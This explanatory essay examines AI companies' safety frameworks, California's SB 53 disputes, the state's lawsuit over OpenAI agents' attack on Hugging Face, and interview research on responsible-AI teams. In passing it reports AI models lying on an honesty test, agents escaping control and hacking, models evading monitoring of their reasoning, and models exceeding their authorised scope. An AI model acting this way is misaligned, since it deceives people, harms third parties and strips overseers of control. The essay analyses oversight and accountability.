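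In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. An early online review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the framework's clearer structure and its new attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the text "isn't much of a commitment".

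In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. SaferAI's score and the findings of Coggins and colleagues apply to the April 2025 version.

### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, the first policy of its kind from an AI company. It consisted of if-then promises. For instance, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If it could not do so in time, it would pause. Anthropic replaced this arrangement with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026.

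Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare the versions in detail. They write for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, though the views are their own. These are the main changes they describe:

| Dropped or weakened | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|
| The implied promise to pause if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptable | ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, already in use | A Risk Report every three to six months, with an overall judgement of risk |
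| The promise of security against theft by hostile states, now a recommendation to the whole industry | A senior officer responsible for the policy | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals |
| An "affirmative case" that risks are acceptable once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | An anonymous channel for staff and a yearly outside review of procedures | A promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguards at similar cost |
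| Radiological and nuclear risks | | A new risk category, "high-stakes sabotage", for models that might interfere with their successors |

The old promise to pause was weaker than many people thought. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but a later version widened this exception to let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent ones. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if others did not follow, whereas it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

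Anthropic (2026) argued that it could not meet the strictest requirements on its own. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic also expected less careful developers to take the lead if it stopped while others continued.

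Governments had also been slower to act than Anthropic had hoped, and its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Williams and Freund report a related argument for the change, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

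Anthropic could instead have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would easily meet them. This would have been symbolic compliance with its own rules, and few outsiders would have noticed. Anthropic rejected the option as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Critics objected that Anthropic had let people believe the pause was binding. Williams and Freund think this reaction is understandable and share several other concerns. Without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and a pause would have been a far more convincing warning to governments than a critical report. Other companies may weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. If the problem can only be solved collectively, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation. Anthropic also still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to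 leave out of the public reports, and independent review is required only in narrow circumstances.

After initial doubts, Williams and Freund came to see the new version more favourably. They describe three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, falling behind its competitors. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why, and published more about its risks. They prefer the last option because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow.

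This argument is persuasive if Anthropic would never have paused, but a promise can affect some decisions even if it fails in others. Suppose breaking the promise would cost Anthropic $500 million in lost trust. It would accept a pause that cost $300 million and refuse one that cost $2 billion. Dropping the promise makes Anthropic more honest about the expensive pause, but also removes a reason to accept the cheaper one. Short pauses are possible, since OpenAI stopped some of its training for weeks in 2026 while competitors carried on. A pause to build security against hostile states would probably have to last much longer.

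Anthropic's experience also suggests that firm promises have some effect. The company says the old RSP pushed it to develop better filters against chemical and biological misuse, because it needed them to meet ASL-3. It hopes the Roadmap's non-binding goals will create the same pressure. They might, if missing a public goal is embarrassing enough, but the filters are evidence only for the effect of a requirement.

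The Risk Reports are the most substantial addition. They cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it decided to proceed. No other leading developer did this in a structured way when Williams and Freund wrote. Not all of this work goes beyond the legal minimum. Williams and Freund note that the contents appear broadly consistent with what Anthropic must already report under SB 53 and the EU code. The public still benefits from seeing information that might otherwise go only to regulators.

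## Whether AI companies follow the safety rules they wrote

California can fine a large AI developer for breaking the developer's own safety framework, but someone has to notice the breach first. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has done much of the public checking so far by tracking AI companies' safety policies and alleging breaches. Like any outsider, it relies mostly on what the companies publish.

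### How an outsider checks a promise

Checking whether a company followed its safety rules starts with finding the exact text in force on the day it released the model, because companies often revise their frameworks. A model that OpenAI released in February 2026 falls under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. One released that June also falls under the separate legal document that OpenAI published in May. Archived copies help to identify the right version, since a company's website may show only the latest one.

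The next part of a promise is its trigger, the event or finding that makes it apply. xAI's framework of August 2025 had an unusually clear one. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, reports that the framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. The number made the problem easy to see, but xAI and Gallagher could still disagree about which models it covered. SB 53 was not yet in force, so xAI faced no fine under it.

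Most triggers depend on the company's judgement of its own model, which an outsider can rarely repeat. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, said that its triggers had put "an enormous amount of pressure" on that judgement, though he did not think Anthropic had judged unreasonably.

The outsider then looks for evidence of the required action in system cards, blog posts and other public records. If the company promised to publish something and the outsider can't find it, the company has probably broken its promise. But if the company only promised to do something, it may have done it without telling anyone.

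A company's silence about a safeguard is stronger evidence that it skipped the safeguard when companies that carry it out usually say so. Suppose 80% of companies carry out a certain safeguard, and those that skip it publish nothing about it. If 90% of the companies that carry it out publish the fact, the chance that a silent company did so is about 29%. If only 30% publish it, the chance is about 74%. A missing test result in a system card is therefore stronger evidence of a skipped safeguard than a missing description of the locks on a data centre, because companies disclose test results more often.

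### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In the system card, OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as High capability in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". The safeguards included automated monitoring and a programme that limits advanced uses to trusted customers (Fortune, 2026).

Those measures mainly address people who misuse the model. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out separate safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model works against its developer's intentions. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes these as protections against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework required them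 for any model with High cyber capability.

It was fairly clear that OpenAI had not fully applied these safeguards, since its defence was that the framework did not require them. Gallagher adds that OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The dispute was therefore about when the framework required the safeguards. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said in the system card that it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models with High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

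Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, two other critics who examined the wording, agreed. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy because one of its earlier, less advanced models already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

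OpenAI's staff may well have intended this reading. The extra condition makes some sense, because a model that can hack but cannot work alone for long seems less likely to escape control. But a clarification published alongside the model it exempts is weak evidence of what the rule meant beforehand, and SB 53 holds a company to the framework it published. OpenAI also handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It treated the model as having High cyber capability as a precaution, without definitive evidence, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy without a definitive test, so OpenAI did not have to apply the additional safeguards.

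In July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, Fortune (2026) reported. The attack involved experimental models, so it cannot settle what the framework required in February, but it suggests that the safeguards are much more than a technicality.

### The missing risk tiers

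In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that since May OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra, without assigning any of the risk tiers in its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the system cards for these models did not mention the tiers. If a court counted each release as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

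OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 and repeated its description of how its two frameworks relate. It did not say in either statement whether it had assigned the tiers privately.

Forlini describes the framework as a promise to assign each new model a tier in all four risk categories. The wording that OpenAI actually used is looser:

| Clause in the Governance Framework | Reading against OpenAI | Reading in OpenAI's favour |
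|---|---|---|
| "We estimate systemic risks where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers" | OpenAI has already written the tiers, so using them is practicable | OpenAI decides when tiers are appropriate |
| "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" | A review has to end by placing the model in a tier | Staff can consult the tiers without choosing one |
| "We also publish details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting" | The tier is the main result, so the published details are incomplete without it | Test results are details, with or without a tier |

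The text allows the readings in the last column, but OpenAI may have a different defence. The framework does not explicitly promise to publish a tier, so the absence of tiers from the system cards does not establish a breach. It would be harder for OpenAI to argue that the second clause did not bind it, because that clause describes what OpenAI does when it decides whether to accept a model's remaining risk, without a qualifier such as "where appropriate". If staff never looked at the tiers before releasing Astra, OpenAI broke its framework, but proving that would take internal records.

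The allegation is also stronger for some risks than for others. The framework defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, so OpenAI could not have assigned one. The omission hardly matters for cyberattacks, because OpenAI publicly rated Astra as Critical under the Preparedness Framework, and the threshold for that rating is almost the same as the legal document's Tier 3.

Loss of control is the serious case because the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent category. OpenAI did publish some relevant evidence in its safety overview for Astra. It reported that models of this class could evade monitoring of their written reasoning "under adversarial conditions", mostly when testers had instructed them to. The problem seemed largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning, and Astra was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This evidence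 is relevant to Tier 2, which requires both reliable evasion and expert-level work, but readers cannot tell which tier OpenAI thought it supported.

California may have a better argument under SB 53's reporting duty, which applies whatever the framework says about tiers. The state could ask whether OpenAI's reports on Astra summarise its assessment of loss of control well enough to meet that duty.

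### What California's Attorney General has done

By December 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta appeared to have announced no SB 53 case over either allegation. In February his office declined to confirm or deny that it was investigating OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. In August he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of September he subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His department said it was also monitoring whether the AI industry was complying with California's laws.

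On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack and other incidents. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. Pho (2026) had reported in September, in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that SB 53 did not cover the attack, which is probably why the state sued under the older laws.

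The lawsuit still concerns rules that OpenAI wrote for itself. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. A company could therefore be liable for a misleading safety assurance even if it was never in the company's framework.

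The state wants court orders against the alleged misconduct, any profits OpenAI made from it, and $2,500 per defendant for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, though the court could well count differently. An order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fine.

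An investigator can learn things that a reader of system cards cannot, such as the figure of 80. That figure comes from OpenAI and, as IBTimes UK points out, does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Even a subpoena has limits, though. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports the state's claim that OpenAI withheld details of the full set of incidents and supplied mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI told reporters that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. The state's allegations were untested when it filed them.

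### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 models. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promised in its Frontier Safety Framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

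Gallagher's account is the Midas Project's version of events. When the group asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had done additional safety evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card (Google's name for a system card). The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

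The higher score looks like a material increase, although part of it could come from Deep Think spending more time on each answer. But Google promised to evaluate the model, and it says it did. If so, Google may have kept its promise while leaving the public with an out-of-date report for a week. The delay could matter more under SB 53's reporting duty than under Google's own framework.

### Scores on the 2023 White House pledges

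These disputes each concern a single promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest attempt to score many companies on many promises, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It covers eight pledges that AI companies made to the Biden administration, including testing models before release, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024.

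The researchers turned the eight pledges into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of the promised work. It seems very unlikely that 11 technology companies did nothing to protect their models, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences to potential thieves. The scores are more informative about pledges that involve publishing something. They also favour companies that write a lot about themselves, which may have helped OpenAI. The pledges did not set precise standards, so the researchers had to decide what counted as keeping each one.

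Later scoring has only partly filled the gap. For its AI Safety Index of December 2025, the Future of Life Institute sent eight companies a survey and graded them on a wider range of practices. The highest grade was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI. SaferAI's more recent scores cover only companies' promises. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review guided by more than 100 experts and cited by Gallagher, found that outside assessments of compliance were still limited.

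### Restraint that no law required

Companies also sometimes hold back when no law requires them to. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It moved the model into isolated testing and committed to outside evaluation, according to Goryachev (2026) in *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released*. Goryachev's title is slightly exaggerated, because OpenAI paused only the internal work that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

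OpenAI was following its voluntary policy, not its legal document, so California probably could not have fined it under SB 53 if it had carried on. OpenAI acted before it was certain, even though this slowed work on its next flagship model. In that respect, it was stricter with itself than it had been over the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex.

Outsiders can verify that OpenAI announced the restrictions, later rated Astra as Critical, and began releasing the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement. Anyone with access can also test whether the public version refuses dangerous requests. Outsiders cannot see how much work OpenAI stopped, how well it isolated the model, or whether the new safeguards were ready when work resumed. The short interval might mean that OpenAI moved quickly or that the restrictions were light.

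Later that month OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's account that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Dropping a planned flagship release is expensive, and a company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen something cheaper.

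OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to check than a release would have been. Anyone can see whether the company is selling a model under that name, but SB 53 requires no public report on a shelved model, so outsiders cannot examine the tests that reportedly stopped it. OpenAI could also keep using the model internally or release a revised version under another name. It sends its summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, and the public may never see them.

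OpenAI may also have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly to avoid a lawsuit. No law required it to do so, but Bonta had been investigating the company since August, and another escape by a newly released model would have strengthened his case.

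## What safety teams are able to decide

OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in internal tests, so test results can sometimes stop even a flagship launch. Outsiders do not know who raised the concern or how hard anyone had to argue for it. A safety framework may name who formally approves a release, but it rarely describes how much time, information and influence the safety staff have. Most of the evidence about these conditions comes from interviews with safety staff.

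### The research on responsible AI teams

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched academic databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed studies that gathered evidence from people who work on AI in industry, which ruled out papers that only proposed a tool or a set of principles.

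The 161 studies mostly record what practitioners say about their own jobs. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work, and only two ran controlled experiments.

Those accounts do describe progress. In the earlier studies, developers often discovered bias by chance or after a public complaint, and testing products for unfair treatment of different groups depended on a few enthusiasts. Studies since 2023 more often describe routine tests, standard documentation and specialist jobs such as responsible AI engineer. Awareness has grown too. Most comparisons over time involve different samples, but for one reviewed study Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought people had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

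More than 120 of the 161 papers nevertheless mention that companies often give this work low priority compared with other AI development. This is a count of papers, not companies, and it gives a passing remark the same weight as a main finding. Responsible AI staff also have an interest in saying that their field deserves more money. Still, the complaint recurs from 2019 to 2025, and it is compatible with the progress, since a company can hire a fairness specialist and then give her too little time to test anything properly.

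Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, part of a company that develops and sells AI, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. Their conclusions are unflattering to the industry, so I see no sign that the affiliation softened them. The larger gap is that the studies barely cover people at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Most also concern older kinds of machine learning rather than generative AI.

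*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) and *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) are interview studies that give more detail on what happens to a concern raised inside a company. Only the first is among the 161.

| | Ali and colleagues | Ahlawat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 25, including four with machine-learning staff who did not specialise in responsible AI | 26, all with people who worked on AI ethics |
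| Employers | Technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees | Five business technology companies and three social media companies, with 300 to 300,000 employees |
| Who is missing | Many of the 150 or more people contacted, some of whom cited non-disclosure agreements | Legal and policy staff, and researchers who did not work with product teams |
| Other evidence | About 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars | None |

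Both teams found participants partly through LinkedIn and personal referrals, and both kept the companies anonymous, so readers cannot ask the employers for their side. Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a policy brief on the first study, claims that relatively few companies have made meaningful changes. The study's 25 interviews cannot establish how many have, but they are much better evidence of how a concern gets lost inside a company.

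### Who notices a problem

A safety team can only examine products it knows about. Many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed learned about new products through personal contacts, because nobody was required to tell them. Companies often had no complete record of their own AI models. In some cases the original developers had left, and nobody fully understood what they had built. One participant could not access a product in the form customers would use, and had to write scripts to collect its outputs.

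Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but product managers decide what a product should do and when it should launch, so they are the people such a team most needs to reach. A director at another large company, which academics had repeatedly criticised for racial bias in its algorithms, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because the company was well managed and fairness problems rarely surfaced.

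Personal contacts are also easily lost. Technology companies reorganise often, and one intern had three bosses in three months. With each change, a safety team can lose the colleague who used to warn it about new projects.

To gain influence within a company, safety teams start either with widely used products, where results are easy to notice, or with easy fixes in minor products, where they meet little resistance. They also run workshops and compile lists of the company's models. The most durable method is to build a measurement into software that engineers already use. Several teams added fairness measures to their companies' A/B testing systems, which compare two versions of a product on real users. Engineers then see the fairness results next to the business results without having to invite anyone in.

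A built-in test can become box-ticking if the people running it don't understand it. One study reviewed by Deng and colleagues found practitioners applying every fairness measure in a toolkit, whether or not it suited their model, and then using the results to argue that the model was fair.

### When the company asks for advice

Participants in both studies said that product teams often came to them late. Participants in Ali and colleagues' study described good experiences when a product team asked for advice while the product was still an idea. More often, the team asked after it had trained the model and was preparing to launch.

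Suppose collecting better training data would take three weeks at the design stage. Once the model exists, the company must also retrain it and repeat its tests, which might take ten weeks in total. If the launch is four weeks away, the safety team can at best suggest a filter on the model's outputs. One person Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had therefore stopped spending much time on bigger changes and concentrated on fixes that were still possible at the end.

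Some of those late fixes are poor. One company added a list of blocked words before publicly demonstrating its new products, and the list broke other systems at the company. A filter can still reduce harm, but it leaves the cause in place and may not work in the next product.

Several companies had made ethics review a compulsory part of product releases, usually after a period when it was optional. Product teams then expected the review and had a reason to think about harms in advance. Some of Ali and colleagues' participants doubted that a checklist alone would fix a product, but thought it could alert an expert to a problem, who would then ask harder questions.

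A compulsory review does not guarantee that reviewers will have any influence. One scientist, whose employer had well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures, joined work on a high-priority product three months before launch and remembers being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." A review becomes a formality when its findings cannot change the launch date.

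Fortune (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the situation, that OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before launch. That might be enough time for a modest update with well-prepared tests, but far too little for a model with new abilities. Whether a bad result on the eighth day could have postponed the launch matters at least as much, but is unclear from the report.

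### Who can delay a launch

In both studies, the people responsible for the product usually made the decision. Product managers controlled the schedule and much of the budget, and their companies judged them on launches, revenue or user numbers. A former engineer and ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a colleague's launch.

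Ahlawat and colleagues describe a dispute over a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it saw the feature as a selling point. It kept the feature but accepted the ethics team's stricter advice on other parts of the system. This was substantive safety work because it changed the product, even though the ethics team lost the original dispute.

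Several participants thought product managers should have the final say, because someone has to weigh risk against cost and the benefit to users, and a team responsible only for preventing harm might block too much. I think that is a fair argument for giving the decision to someone who considers all three, but a weaker one for giving it to a product manager whose promotion depends on launching.

Companies can send the dispute to an executive who is responsible for both sides. According to Fortune, Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive makes the final decision, unless a board committee reverses it. This can work well if the executive is willing to lose money over a safety concern. Ahlawat and colleagues' participants said that sympathetic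 leaders had won them staff, money and changes to products. But the team's influence then depends on one person, and may end when that person leaves or sales fall.

Another solution is to require approval. A few of Ali and colleagues' participants worked at companies where product teams had to complete an impact assessment at the start of development, and a committee had to approve any product with a "sensitive use". Under this rule, the product team has to convince the committee to allow the launch, instead of the safety team having to convince somebody to stop it.

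A committee can also approve everything without reading it. Some participants in Ahlawat and colleagues' study said that senior leaders read the documents closely and asked whether data had been cherry-picked. But they were describing their own companies' reviews, and the study does not report how often a committee refused a launch.

Safety teams gain power in a crisis. During an election or after embarrassing news stories, executives wanted quick fixes and let these teams impose them. The extra power was temporary, though one engineer said an emergency measure for sensitive content had led to a broader, longer-lasting project.

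### What counts as resolved

Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics teams had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem has little effect on the product team, while fixing it may delay a launch or remove a feature. Many participants could describe their measurements at length but admitted they knew little about what the product team decided. A team in that position might record a concern as resolved because it has delivered its analysis.

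Companies with formal reviews usually divided fixes into those they needed before launch and those that could wait for a later version. This is sensible if someone enforces the later dates, but product teams typically planned two weeks to three months ahead and repeatedly postponed work outside their official goals. Participants working on generative AI at different companies said that people inside the company already knew about some of the faults that made the news after a release. Some of their colleagues may have honestly misjudged how serious those faults were, and several participants thought a company had to see how people used a product before it could set the right limits.

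Teams also struggle to agree on what result is good enough. When participants in Ali and colleagues' study introduced engineers to fairness tests, the engineers asked for a pass mark, such as 80% or 85%, but often no law or professional standard supplied one. Setting an arbitrary mark can encourage engineers to aim just above it, but without any mark a product team can accept almost any result.

The standard of proof can also be higher for safety restrictions. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to find evidence that a safety restriction would save more money than it cost. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there, and without it, the company kept pursuing engagement by default.

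Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often a product fails a test and the company approves it anyway. Suppose a fairness test flags 40 product updates in a year, and the company launches 34 of them unchanged. The test led to a change or cancellation in six cases, or 15%. That might be a good record if most of the 34 were false alarms, so someone would need to examine a sample of them. This rate would still be much more informative than the number of tests the company ran.

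### What happens to the person who raised the concern

A delayed launch is easy to notice, even when nobody sees the disaster the delay may have prevented. Ali and colleagues found that companies judged staff on launches and business results, so raising a concern could damage someone's career even if nobody intended to punish them. One participant said that calling loudly for a delay was risky because the normal process did not provide for it.

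Another participant, whom the researchers call Dave, had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to be the one who discovered a serious problem close to a launch, and he thought he might then have to become a whistleblower without any protection. He also thought staff in his position were often too junior to tell a team to cancel a product.

Participants said the pressure was often worse for people from marginalised groups, who may feel a stronger duty to speak about discrimination and face more hostility when they do. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines. People at many companies knew about her case, so it could discourage staff who had never worked with her.

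Some people lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to any concern they raised. Several participants in Ahlawat and colleagues' study lost their jobs in layoffs before or after their interviews. Another participant had to continue some of the AI ethics work as a volunteer after the company laid off a senior employee. Technology companies were cutting many kinds of jobs at the time, so these layoffs are not evidence of retaliation, but they suggest that some executives considered the work optional.

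A reporting channel becomes a formality when staff believe that using it will harm them. They stop reporting problems, and an executive may then take the silence to mean that the products are safe. Legal protection for whistleblowers can reduce the risk of dismissal, but it helps less when someone is quietly passed over for promotion.

### How regulation strengthens a team and narrows its work

Deng and colleagues identified four arguments that practitioners use to win support for their work: that it takes less effort than people fear, that it protects long-term profit and reputation, that customers want it, and that present or future laws require it. Several of the reviewed studies warn that the profit argument leads companies to do only the work that looks good or pays. At some companies, work on explaining how a model reaches its results gained support after customers asked for it.

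Ahlawat and colleagues found that the legal argument was the most effective. One participant said that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, it "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement." A law can also lead companies to fund the work. Some had set up whole teams to document their models or to reduce unfairness in how ads are delivered. A team that must document every model also has a reason to ask about every model, which helps it notice problems. Even a law that has not yet taken effect can help, because executives want to prepare for it.

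Participants in both studies mostly wanted more regulation. They thought that fines would get executives' attention and that clear standards would spare staff from settling difficult questions of fairness alone. Some worried that a uniform rule could do harm, for instance by forcing every platform to collect data on its users' race or sex.

A team that gains influence from a law may have less time for other work. Suppose four members of a ten-person team do legally required work and six work on other risks. A new law creates enough required work for eight more people, but the company hires only five. The team now has 15 people, with 12 doing required work and three working on other risks. Despite the bigger budget, people are safer only if the added required work prevents more harm than the work it displaced.

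Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants said that as their teams moved towards compliance, they had less time to explain AI decisions to users and give users more control. One felt the team now served the company rather than "the people who are actually going to be using these products". Waldman described a similar narrowing of privacy staff's work. SB 53 gives managers at AI companies a strong reason to pay for work on catastrophic risk but none to pay for work on biased hiring software, which the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes.

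Staff can try to protect the remaining work by presenting it as product quality. This description is often accurate, since users dislike a chatbot that invents facts or insults them. The approach works less well for harm to a small group of users or to people who don't use the product. A product manager working on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that if there was no legal risk and a fix would badly hurt the product, there was "virtually no way" to get it done. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the simplest version a company can launch.

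### The computing power promised to OpenAI's Superalignment team

The interviews for both studies took place in 2023 or earlier, and neither study identifies any frontier AI laboratory. The best-known evidence about those laboratories comes from former employees, particularly those who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI created the team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike.

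When it announced the team, OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", compute being the computing power used to train and run AI models. A half-dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it got far less than this, and only from the company's ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. A team member quoted by OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, said that OpenAI often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised amount, and that this stopped the team from doing its work.

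According to one of Fortune's sources, cited by Quartz, OpenAI never made clear whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. The promise also covered only computing power that OpenAI had already secured, so OpenAI could have kept it while giving the team a shrinking share of the total. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units, and its total supply then doubled every year, from 100 in the first year to 800 in the fourth. Twenty units a year would fall from 20% of the total to 2.5%, and five units a year would fall from 5% to about 0.6%.

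OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. In a letter to US senators later in 2024, it said the promise covered safety work across the whole company and was being kept. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the same publicly. This answers a different complaint from the one the former staff had made. The original announcement introduced a new team and promised the computing power to that team's effort, so the staff's reading seems more natural to me. The promise is also much easier to keep under OpenAI's reading, because a company decides which of its work counts as safety.

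Leike resigned in May 2024 after what he described as a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders about priorities. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Sutskever left too, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024). Over the months to August, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff left, according to Fortune. Dissolving the team removed the group that could most easily complain about the missing computing power, although dissolving a safety team is not always a loss, since moving its researchers into other groups can bring them closer to the products.

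These accounts are not a representative sample, because people who resign in protest have more reason to talk to journalists than people who are content. The half-dozen sources may also all have shared one small team's grievance. Leike later joined Anthropic, a competitor, although he had made his criticism when he resigned. Current employees have the opposite incentive, since they may own shares and want to keep their jobs. The accounts are also from 2024 and mostly about one company, so they provide little evidence about OpenAI's teams in 2026 and none about Google DeepMind's. However, OpenAI could easily let others check the central claim by publishing how much computing power the Superalignment team requested and how much it received.

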